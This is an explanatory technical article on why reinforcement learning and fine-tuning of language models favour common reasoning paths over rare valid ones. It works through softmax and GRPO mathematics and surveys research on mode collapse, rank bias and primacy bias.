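# Easy and hard chains of thought in language-model post-training, and why fine-tuning favours shortcut reasoning

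## What post-training does to a model's chains of reasoning

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is the shorter rounds of training that follow, which teach the model to answer questions, write code or solve mathematical problems. Models usually work through a difficult problem in writing before they answer, and this written work is called a chain of thought. Most problems allow several chains, some of which the pretrained model writes often and others hardly ever. Post-training on reasoning tasks tends to make the common chains more common, while valid but rare chains can become even rarer, including some needed to solve certain problems.

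Researchers disagree about why this happens, how often, and whether the loss matters. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know how a model comes to write one chain rather than another, and what training changes.

### One unlikely step makes the whole path rare

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

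$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2.2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1. Probabilities always sum to one, so training that raises the first token's probability lowers the second's, even if nothing was wrong with the second. The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Because each draw is random, the same question can produce two different chains when asked twice.

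The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes this as

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The same rule holds if one groups tokens into steps of reasoning. Four steps at 0.9 each give a path with probability 0.66. Change one of the four to 0.01 and the path drops to 0.007, however natural the other three steps are.

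In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a path of reasoning easy if every step in it is likely under the base model (the model before the training in question) and hard if at least one step is unlikely. They count a step as one assertion, such as a sentence or an equation, so two wordings of the same thought belong to the same path. In one of their simulations, the easy path to an answer had a probability of 0.413, two paths with one unlikely step each had 0.075, and a path with two unlikely steps had 0.004.

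### Two questions about decimals

Bu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a seemingly trivial question, whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. One way to answer is to compare the digits from left to right. The 3s match and 9 is greater than 1, so the answer is yes. Another way is to calculate, for instance by subtracting 3.11 from 3.9 to get 0.79. Both chains reach the correct answer.

Suppose the question is instead whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. The sums are still 3.9 and 3.11, but a model that compares digits from the left compares 0 with 2 and wrongly answers no. It has to calculate the sums to answer correctly. In Bu and colleagues' example, the digit comparison is the easy path and the calculation is the hard one.

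They distinguish between valid and correct paths. A path is *valid* for a task if it solves some instances of the task, and *correct* for an instance if it solves that one. Comparing digits is a valid path for comparing numbers, and it is correct for the plain question but incorrect for the question with sums. Their example also includes a path that treats the decimals as software versions, where 3.11 comes after 3.9. That path is valid for ordering releases of a program but invalid for comparing numbers, so a rare path isn't necessarily useful for the task. A hard path also doesn't imply a hard problem. Adding 0.8 to 3.1 is easy, and the path is hard only because the base model rarely starts on it.

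In the example, suppose a base model starts with the digit comparison 90% of the time and the calculation 10% of the time, and carries out either without mistakes. (These figures are invented.) It then gets the plain question right every time and the sums question right 10% of the time.

### Learning from written solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example solutions written by people or other models. The model receives the question and the solution so far, and training adjusts its parameters to make the next token of the solution more probable. Training does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, summed over the solution.

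If the written solution opens with the calculation, which the model gave a probability of 0.1, that opening adds 2.3 to the loss. Opening with the digit comparison, which had a probability of 0.9, would add 0.1. Under the softmax, one small training step raises the score of the written choice in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.9 for the calculation and 0.1 for the digit comparison. SFT can therefore strongly reinforce a step the model rarely takes, as long as someone has put that step in the data. The datasets are large. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a family of mathematical models, describes SFT on 776,000 worked problems.

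### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions instead of training on supplied ones. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that reached correct answers more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the existing method of training on human preferences and replaced its learned preference model with a verification function. In Lambert's example, the model has to add up the primes below 20. The program extracts the number in the answer box, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests.

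*DéjàQ* (2026) condenses the goal into one line. Training maximises the expected value of

$$r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the sampled answer with its chain, $r$ the reward of 0 or 1, and $\pi_\theta$ the model under training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

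**The policy gradient.** Leaving the penalty aside, the update has a simple shape. With words in place of most of the symbols, Lambert's formula for it is

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \text{verdict} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{step} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The gradient term, marked $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes the chosen step more probable after the text so far. The verdict is a number that scores the outcome. The update makes the step more likely if the verdict is positive and less likely if it is negative.

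Training usually scores a step by its advantage, which measures how much better the step does than the model's average from the same point. On the sums question, the model succeeds 10% of the time on average. It always succeeds once it has begun to calculate, so that step has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The digit comparison never succeeds, so its advantage is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. On the plain question, both openings always succeed, so both advantages are zero and training changes nothing.

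With a softmax, the average change in a step's score is its probability times its advantage, in units of the learning rate. The calculation has a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.9, so it gains 0.09 per sample. At a starting probability of 0.001, it would gain about 0.001. A rare step with a large advantage still gains slowly, because reinforcement learning can reward a step only after the model writes it, a limit that SFT doesn't have.

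**GRPO.** In practice nobody knows the true averages. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeekMath introduced, estimates them by sampling a group of answers to the same problem and scoring each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If one of ten answers to the sums question is correct, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −0.33. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If the model does the calculation with probability 0.1, about 35% of groups of ten would contain no correct answer. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per problem. A group of that size would be very unlikely to contain no correct answer here, but a path with a probability of 0.004 would still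 be missing from 77% of groups.

Two details of GRPO affect how a model learns rare reasoning steps. When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces the whole chain, including detours and mistakes. GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move while training reuses a batch of samples. Once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction of the update, GRPO stops pushing the probability further that way. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops rising just above 0.012 until the next batch. Lambert warns that this can stop a model from learning key reasoning steps that start with a low probability. However, the limit only takes effect when training takes several steps per batch, and many runs, including DeepSeekMath's,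 take only one.

**The KL penalty.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In RLVR, $P$ is the distribution of the model being trained and $Q$ is that of the reference, usually the model at the start of training. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for diverging from the reference, and DeepSeekMath set it to 0.04. Suppose the reference gives digits a probability of 0.9 and calculation 0.1, and the trained model stops calculating altogether. The divergence is then ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, so the penalty is about 0.004, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model would also lose reward on the sums question, but on the plain question it would lose only the 0.004.

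Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common since the shift to reasoning models and that many RLVR codebases disable them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that have omitted the penalty.

Developers rarely use SFT or RLVR alone. Lambert describes the recipe for DeepSeek R1, an early open reasoning model, as SFT on more than 100,000 samples, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, then a final mixed round of reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models with both methods and distil them into one. So the "base model" in an RLVR experiment may already have been through SFT, as DeepSeekMath's had. A reasoning path that looks rare in that model may have been more common earlier in training.

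### Counting what a model can still solve

A single attempt says little about rare paths. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.01, a pass@64 of 0.47 and a pass@256 of 0.92. If the model's probability of solving a problem is zero, pass@k is zero for any number of attempts.

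Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. For example, a base model might solve one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, then after training always solve the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, while its average pass@64 would fall from 0.98 to 0.5. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes this trade-off as a frequent result of RLVR, though researchers dispute how far it reflects a real loss of solvable problems.

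### What "easy" and "shortcut" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary. "Easy" can mean likely under the base model, as it does for Bu and colleagues and, by default, below. It can also mean predictable, in that the text so far determines what comes next. A chain can be predictable but unlikely. When a model adds two long numbers column by column, each new digit follows from the text already written, but the base model may almost never start writing out columns.

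"Easy" can also mean short. Each extra step multiplies a path's probability by another number below one, but a short path can still be less likely than a long one. A hundred steps at 0.99 give a path with probability 0.37, while three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.04. Fifty steps at 0.9 give only 0.005 although no single step is unusual, which is a reason to judge a path by its least likely step rather than its total probability. Length also affects training, because standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer, so each token counts for less in a longer answer. In Lambert's worked example, each token has a weight of 1/4 in a four-token answer and 1/7 in a seven-token answer, before averaging across answers.

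"Shortcut" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a valid but narrow rule, such as comparing digits from left to right, which is sound within its range and fails outside it. It can mean skipping steps, as when a model answers the sums question with "3.9 is greater than 3.11, so yes", having either done the additions without showing them or guessed. It can also mean reaching a right answer by wrong reasoning, as when a model writes 0.8 + 3.1 = 4.1, compares this with 3.11 and says yes.

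An automatic check of the final answer gives the same reward to every chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer, since, as Lambert notes, the check works regardless of how the model got there. In Bu and colleagues' mathematical model, by contrast, only paths that are correct for the given question are rewarded, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets no reward. Their results concern narrow rules displacing fuller reasoning, and do not explain why a model might come to reason badly and still be right.

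### Where the idea of simplicity bias comes from

Researchers suspected that training favours easy solutions before reasoning models existed. Work on image classifiers and other neural networks in the late 2010s found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Most researchers considered this simplicity bias useful, since it seemed to explain why large networks do not just memorise their data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that it can also do harm. For example, a classifier that tells swans from bears by colour will do well on most images but fail on polar bears. They built artificial datasets with several usable features and defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. In one dataset, the simplest feature predicted the label 95%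 of the time and each of the complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test cases right; with that feature removed, they learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave the idea a rigorous definition for small networks. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied it in the pretraining of a language model, BERT. Suppressing an early, simple grammatical strategy for the first 3,000 steps improved the model later on, although the gain stopped being significant in longer runs. None of these studies concerns chains of thought, and "simple" in Shah and colleagues' sense describes the shape of a boundary, not a probability under a base model. Bu and colleagues borrow the term for RLVR, but that does not establish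 that the same mechanism operates there.

### What makes the easy path win?

In the decimal example so far, training does not favour the easy path. Neither path has an advantage on the plain question, and every update on the sums question favours the calculation. This can change if the calculation goes wrong one time in five and the model chooses its opening without telling the two kinds of question apart. The calculation then does worse than average on the plain question, where it loses 0.018 per sample, but it gains 0.072 per sample on the sums question. If plain questions outnumber sums by more than four to one, the calculation declines overall, and the model loses its only way of solving the sums questions.

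On that account, the reward itself causes the problem, because the easy path is right more often across the training set. Bu and colleagues argue for a version of this, assuming that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability under the base model. Lochab and colleagues argue instead that the reward is the same for every correct answer, and that the easy path gets its lead from chance in sampling, which the updates then amplify. Other researchers look to earlier causes, such as what pretraining made learnable, or to the order in which a model learns the parts of a written solution during SFT. Some report that reinforcement learning can make rare paths common. All of these views are compatible with the formulas above, but they differ on what makes the easy path win in a real training run.

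## The view that rewards are neutral and the update rule picks the winner

Bu and colleagues' explanation needs the easy path to be right more often than the rare one. Lochab and colleagues propose an explanation without that requirement, in which the reward is neutral between correct answers and training favours the common ones because of how it turns rewards into updates.

### Every split earns the same reward

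Without the KL penalty, RLVR maximises the probability of giving any correct answer at all:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+(x)} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^+(x)$ is the set of correct answers to problem $x$. If a problem has three correct answers, a model that always gives the first scores 1, and so does a model that gives each of them a third of the time. Lochab and colleagues prove that every distribution with all its probability on correct answers maximises this objective, and they call the objective indifferent to how the model divides its probability among those answers. In their analysis of training, an "answer" means a cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy, so it corresponds roughly to a path.

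Something other than the reward has to settle the split. GRPO samples $K$ answers to a problem and gives every correct one the same advantage, $A^+$. An answer with probability $\pi$ turns up $K\pi$ times on average, so a path the model takes 40% of the time gets ten times as many upward pushes as a path it takes 4% of the time. For two correct answers, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each update:

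$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K \,\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the effective learning rate. The change is positive whenever $y_1$ is the more common answer, and for a given $A^+$ it grows as the gap widens.

However, $A^+$ shrinks as more of the sampled answers are correct. If a fraction $V$ of them is correct, GRPO's formula gives $A^+ = \sqrt{(1-V)/V}$, which is 1.13 when 44% are correct and 0.10 when 99% are. Once every answer is correct, the split stops changing, just as nothing changed on the plain decimal question.

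Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The comparison understates their result, because under the formula above the more common answer's share grows on average. In the standard urn, each colour's share stays constant on average, and one colour comes to dominate only by luck.

Rare answers are also missing from many groups. Lochab and colleagues put the threshold at $1/K$, which is 12.5% in their language-model runs, where they drew eight answers per problem. They conclude that an answer far below the threshold gets effectively no gradient and can't recover. This is too strong as a claim about averages, because a rare answer gets the full push when it does appear. Its average update therefore remains proportional to its probability, with no abrupt change at $1/K$. In practice the worry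 is reasonable, because their runs went through the problems only twice. Over those two passes, an answer with a constant 4% probability would have a 52% chance of never appearing for a given problem.

A path can also gain probability when a group misses it. Suppose the eight samples are three copies of the easy correct path and five copies of the same wrong answer. If the easy path has a probability of 40% and the wrong answer 56%, the wrong answer's falling score frees slightly more probability than the easy path's rising score takes up, so the missed path gains a little.

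Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax over 20 outputs, three of them correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started at a ratio of 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the most probable correct output at the start was also the most probable at the end in every run. The entropy of the split among correct outputs fell to 16% of its maximum from the 4:2:1 start and 32% from the 1.5:1.2:1 start, which corresponds to roughly 96% and 90% of the correct probability on the leading output.

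The runs also collapsed in all five seeds when the three correct outputs started out equally likely. One output won three times and the other two won once each. Exact gradients would have kept the three equally likely, so random sampling must have broken the tie before the drift took over. With an uneven start, the drift would occur even without sampling noise.

Unlike this small policy, a language model doesn't keep separate scores for every problem, so an update on one problem changes the parameters it uses for all the others. Lochab and colleagues also trained three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but their main results compare GRPO with other training methods and leave out the untrained models. Those results can show that one method keeps more variety than another, but not how much variety GRPO removed.

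### Two correct paths with exact gradients

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, take sampling noise out of the picture altogether. They let a softmax over outcomes follow the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, they find

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

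Two correct paths $i$ and $j$ have the same advantage, $1 - V$, where $V$ is now the average reward. Therefore $\log(p_i/p_j)$ grows at a rate of $(1-V)(p_i - p_j)$, again in proportion to the difference between their probabilities.

Suppose a model solves a problem by an easy correct path 40% of the time and by a rare correct path 4% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 56%. The average reward $V$ is 0.44. Each path's score $z$ changes at the rate $p(r - V)$, so the easy path's score starts rising at 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.224 and the rare path's at 0.04 × 0.56 = 0.0224.

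The rest of the run follows from a quantity that stays constant. For either correct path,

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-z_i} = -e^{-z_i}\,p_i\,(1-V) = -\frac{1-V}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

because $p_i$ is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum. The right-hand side is the same for both paths, so the difference between their values of $e^{-z}$ never changes. If each score starts at the logarithm of its probability, those values are 25 for the rare path and 2.5 for the easy one, a difference of 22.5. The easy path's value can shrink towards zero as its score climbs without limit. The rare path's value can't drop below 22.5, which means that its score can rise by at most ln(25/22.5), or about 0.105, however long training lasts.

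The effect on the rare path's probability depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a single wrong answer accounts for the 56%, its score falls fast and frees probability for both correct paths. The rare path then rises to about 4.2%, returns to 4% when about 70% of answers are correct, and keeps falling. If the 56% is spread thinly over many wrong answers, none of their scores changes much, and the rare path's probability falls from the first step. A language model is probably between these cases, with a few common wrong answers and many rare ones.

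| Share of answers correct | Rare path, one wrong answer | Rare path, many wrong answers | Rare path if the 10:1 ratio held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (start) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 57% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 83% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.08% | 9.0% |

GRPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. On a single problem, this multiplies every score's rate of change by the same factor, so the probabilities pass through the same values at a different speed.

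Now suppose only the rare path solves a second problem, and the model chooses its path in the same proportions on both problems. Before training, pass@64 on the second problem is 93%. Once the model gets the first problem right 99% of the time, pass@64 falls to 46% if there was one wrong answer, and to 5% if there were many. If the ratio between the correct paths had stayed at 10 to 1, pass@64 would have risen to 99.8%. The reward on the first problem is the same in all three cases.

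Frequency can also outweigh accuracy in the equation from Sinha and colleagues, because a path with a tenth of the probability needs ten times the advantage to keep pace. Suppose the rare path in the example never fails but the easy path sometimes does. At the start of training, the easy path still extends its lead as long as it is right more than about 21% of the time. With exact gradients and unlimited training, the rare path would eventually overtake it, since only the rare path can bring the reward up to 1, but a real run may well end before then.

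### Is the objective to blame, or the step?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the objective itself, maximising expected reward, leads to collapse whatever the exploration strategy or optimisation algorithm. They built a small grid with two destinations that gave the same reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO and a bonus for keeping its choices varied found both early on, but still ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time. Insufficient exploration can't explain this, since the model had already found both destinations.

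But the claim about optimisation algorithms doesn't hold up. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with any number of correct and incorrect paths. They use a mean-field model, which replaces the random samples with their averages. If $y_i$ is a path's share of the total correct probability, they find that it changes at the rate

$$\dot{y}_i = \kappa\, y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

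The factor $\kappa$ sets how fast the shares change. With a perfect checker, it is greatest when half of all answers are correct and falls to zero as the model approaches always right or always wrong. A path gains if its share is larger than the sum of the squared shares. In the worked example, the shares are 0.909 and 0.091 and the sum of their squares is 0.835, so the easy path gains and the rare one loses. With any number of correct paths, the one with the largest initial share ends up with a share of 1. Incorrect paths instead become more equal, because the most common mistake is penalised most often.

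Rad and colleagues then consider mirror ascent, a different kind of step that chooses the new distribution by trading off expected reward against KL divergence from the current model. The solution multiplies each path's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is the path's advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Two correct paths have the same advantage, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and a 10 to 1 ratio between them stays at 10 to 1.

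Mirror ascent maximizes the same expected reward as ordinary gradient ascent, so the objective does not by itself eliminate the rare path. An ordinary gradient step changes each path's score in proportion to its probability, and that extra factor of probability widens the gap between paths. In Lochab and colleagues' account, the training dynamics determine the split between paths, which the objective leaves undetermined. This account fits the mathematics better than Sinha and colleagues' title does.

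The prediction that one correct path ends up with all the probability is a result about Rad and colleagues' equations, and it does not establish that large models behave the same way. They did train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, but they were testing what happens when the checker makes mistakes, and they measured only first-attempt accuracy. The equations also assume plain gradient steps, while most language-model training uses optimisers that rescale the update for each parameter.

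### The optimum that keeps the ratio

An RLVR run with a KL penalty has a different target, because the penalty measures the distance from a fixed reference model. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, start from the known solution to this problem. For a complete chain $\tau$ with reward $r(\tau)$, the best distribution is

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi_{\text{base}}(\tau')\, e^{r(\tau')/\beta}}$$

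All correct chains get the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. In the worked example, a $\beta$ of about 0.21 makes 99% of the answers correct, with 90% on the easy path and 9% on the rare one. A smaller $\beta$ would bring accuracy closer to 100% but leave the ratio of easy to rare at 10 to 1.

Gai and colleagues nevertheless use this model to explain why RLVR reduces variety, and they name two biases. One, *reinforcement bias*, is that a correct chain gains probability in proportion to its probability under the base model. In the example, the easy path gains 50 percentage points and the rare path gains 5. Both grow by a factor of 2.25, so their relative shares don't change. Gai and colleagues say that this sharpens the distribution, but gains of this kind move probability from wrong answers to correct ones without reducing variety among the correct ones.

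Any loss of variety in their model must therefore come from what they call *selection bias*. Training can reward a correct chain only if it appears among the samples drawn from the base model. With eight samples, the easy path in the example would appear 98% of the time and the rare path 28% of the time. If the rare path doesn't appear, it gets no reward, and its probability shrinks along with that of the wrong answers. With the same $\beta$ of 0.21, its probability would drop from 4% to 0.08%, and the ratio of easy to rare paths would rise from 10:1 to 1,260:1. Almost 99% of answers would still be correct.

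Gai and colleagues' model probably makes a miss look more permanent than it is, because it draws its samples once, before training. GRPO draws new samples each time it visits a problem, so it can later find a chain it missed earlier. The model also defines chains as exact sequences of tokens, so two proofs with the same idea but different wording count as two chains. A real language model would presumably learn something about one from a reward for the other.

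Besides selection, a weak penalty can keep a run away from the ratio-keeping optimum. The penalty for abandoning the rare path is tiny, as in the decimal example. Its gradient also does little to restore the ratio once the path is rare, because, like the reward's gradient, it acts on each path's score in proportion to that path's probability. If a model in the example had reached 98% on the easy path, 1% on the rare path and 1% on a single wrong answer, an exact gradient step that includes the penalty would still raise the easy path's score about seven times as much as the rare path's. The ratio of easy to rare would keep growing, even though it is lower at the optimum.

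### Rank bias in theorem proving

The best direct evidence that GRPO neglects rare solutions in a language model comes from formal mathematics. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. This removes a common confound, because faulty reasoning can't pass the check by happening to reach the right answer. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning on proofs, and ran GRPO for one pass over 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each.

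On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly improved the results for up to 16 attempts. The gain then shrank, and at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original. A uniform improvement would have helped at 512 attempts too. If training had raised the probability of every correct proof by 20%, the pass@512 for a theorem with a 1 in 512 chance of success per attempt would have risen from 63% to 70%.

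He and colleagues then ranked the sampled proofs of each of the first 800 training theorems by their probability under the original model. For each rank, they calculated how often a correct proof was more probable after training. Training often raised the probability of correct proofs near the top of the ranking but almost never raised it for those at the bottom, a pattern they call *rank bias*.

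They reproduced it in a small network that chose among 128 actions and earned a reward when the chosen action matched the input well enough. After 200 steps of GRPO, the network's pass@k improved for every k under the standard used in training. Under much stricter standards, which fewer actions could meet, its pass@32 fell. This resembles the worked example, where training on a problem with several solutions makes it harder to solve a problem with fewer.

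In Lean, rank bias did little harm at the scale of the training run itself. Over the single pass, the model being trained with GRPO solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems within its 32 attempts, while the original model solved 7,707 with the same number of attempts. The bias starts to hurt performance when the number of attempts is much larger.

Selection bias can't account for the ranking, because the model had already sampled every proof in it and GRPO had the chance to reinforce each one. He et al. point out that GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely proofs either, since raising a rare proof's probability by 20% counts for as much as raising a common one's by 20%. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, but there are other possibilities. The first 800 theorems made up a twelfth of the run, so if the model trained on them first, most of the change in their proofs came from later training on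 other theorems. Length may also play a part, since a long proof can rank near the bottom without containing a single unlikely step. The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, was evidently too weak to keep the ratios from changing.

### When penalties for wrong answers help the favourite

Another possible explanation is a side effect of penalising mistakes. When training lowers the probability of a sampled answer under a softmax, that answer's score falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other answer's score rises in proportion to its own probability. The most likely of the other answers therefore gains the most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and use it to explain why training too long on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can make even the preferred answers less likely.

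Squeezing is most severe when training penalises something the model was already unlikely to write. Suppose the 56% in the worked example is spread over 56 wrong answers at 1% each, and training penalises one of them with a step of size 1. Its score falls by 0.99, while the easy path's score rises by 0.40 and the rare path's by 0.04. After rescaling, the easy path goes from 40% to 50% and the rare path from 4% to 3.5%, although the model sampled neither of them. If one wrong answer holds the entire 56% instead, penalising it frees so much probability that the rare path rises slightly, to 4.2%.

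In the simplest version of GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero. If each sample were a single choice from one softmax, the side effects of the rewards and penalties on all other answers would therefore cancel exactly. But a language model makes a new choice at every token. Once two chains have diverged, their tokens follow different texts, so nothing offsets the side effects of a penalty on a token in a wrong chain. If that token was unlikely, the penalty makes the model more likely to write what it would usually have written there.

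Deng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a related problem in GRPO. The probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose during training, or fell. They traced this to GRPO penalising every token of a wrong answer equally, including sensible steps that also appear in correct answers. This could explain how a proof could earn a reward and still become less likely in He and colleagues' run, though nobody has shown that it was the cause.

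Other evidence points the opposite way. Gai and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that rewarding correct samples narrows a model's output while penalising wrong ones preserves its variety. The exact-gradient model can't explain this difference, because a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer differ only by a constant and so produce the same average update. The difference may come from chance in sampling. When all the samples for a problem are correct, a scheme that only penalises mistakes doesn't change the model. A scheme that only gives rewards, with no average subtracted, keeps reinforcing whichever correct answers happened to come up, and over many updates this can eliminate a rare path.

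## The view that pretraining limits which paths can be learned

The models in the previous section take a list of paths with probabilities and calculate how an update changes them, but leave out how the network produces those probabilities. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the internal features that a language model acquired during pretraining. They argue that RLVR mostly makes better use of those features. Performance improves quickly on problems that the features already serve, and late or hardly at all on problems that need new ones.

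They call this primacy bias, a term from earlier work on networks that overfit to their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. For a language model, the first experience is pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues classify problems by how often the model solves them, so a hard problem need not involve a hard path, since the model may often take the right path but make mistakes on it.

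### Lazy training and kernel alignment

A network's output $f_\theta(x)$ depends on its parameters in a complicated way, but for small changes a straight-line approximation works well:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f(x)\big|_{\theta_0} \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the vector of parameters at the start of training, and the gradient measures how sensitive the output for $x$ is to each of them. Training is *lazy* if this approximation holds throughout. The gradients then stay fixed, and the network behaves like a linear model with those gradients as its features. Training can change the weights on these features but can't create new features.

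How fast a lazy network learns something depends on its neural tangent kernel, a table containing the dot product of the gradients for every pair of examples. When an entry is large, training on one example strongly changes the output on the other. With a squared-error loss, the error splits into separate patterns across the examples, and each pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the kernel's strength for that pattern. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, the second error is still above 95% of its original size when the first has fallen to 1%.

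Nguyen and colleagues measure how well a task suits the kernel $K$ with a quantity called kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert K \rVert_F \, \lVert y \rVert^2}$$

where $y$ holds the target labels and $\lVert K \rVert_F$ is the overall size of the kernel. In the example with two patterns, the alignment is about 1 for labels that follow the strong pattern and 0.01 for labels that follow the weak one.

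### Skewed pretraining on handwritten digits

Rerunning a large model's pretraining with different data is expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They pretrained a small network on images in which the $i$-th most common digit appeared in proportion to $i^{-\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the most common digit makes up 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%. They then trained the network with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for naming the right digit.

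Coverage shrank when GRPO started from the pretrained network but not when it started from a randomly initialised one. It shrank whether the GRPO data was skewed towards common digits or contained equal numbers of each digit. When the data was skewed towards rare digits, coverage rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A stronger skew in pretraining lowered the kernel alignment on rare digits and delayed learning on them.

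However, the pretrained and randomly initialised networks differ in two ways. The untrained network lacks useful features, but it also guesses each digit about 10% of the time, so 64 guesses almost always include the right one. A pretrained network may give the right label for an unusual image a probability close to zero, and the update rule alone would then be enough to keep it there. Keeping the pretrained features but resetting the output layer would help to separate the effect of the features from that of the starting probabilities. Each image also has a single correct answer and no intermediate steps, so the experiment can't show one correct path displacing another.

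### How far RLVR moves a language model

Nguyen and colleagues took publicly released language models, built the straight-line approximation of each from its starting point, and measured the KL divergence between the model and its approximation. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with SFT. At 0.06, the approximation gives the trained model's choices, on a geometric average, 94% of the probability that the trained model gives them, and at 12.7 it gives them less than 1/300,000. Internal activations also changed much less under reinforcement learning.

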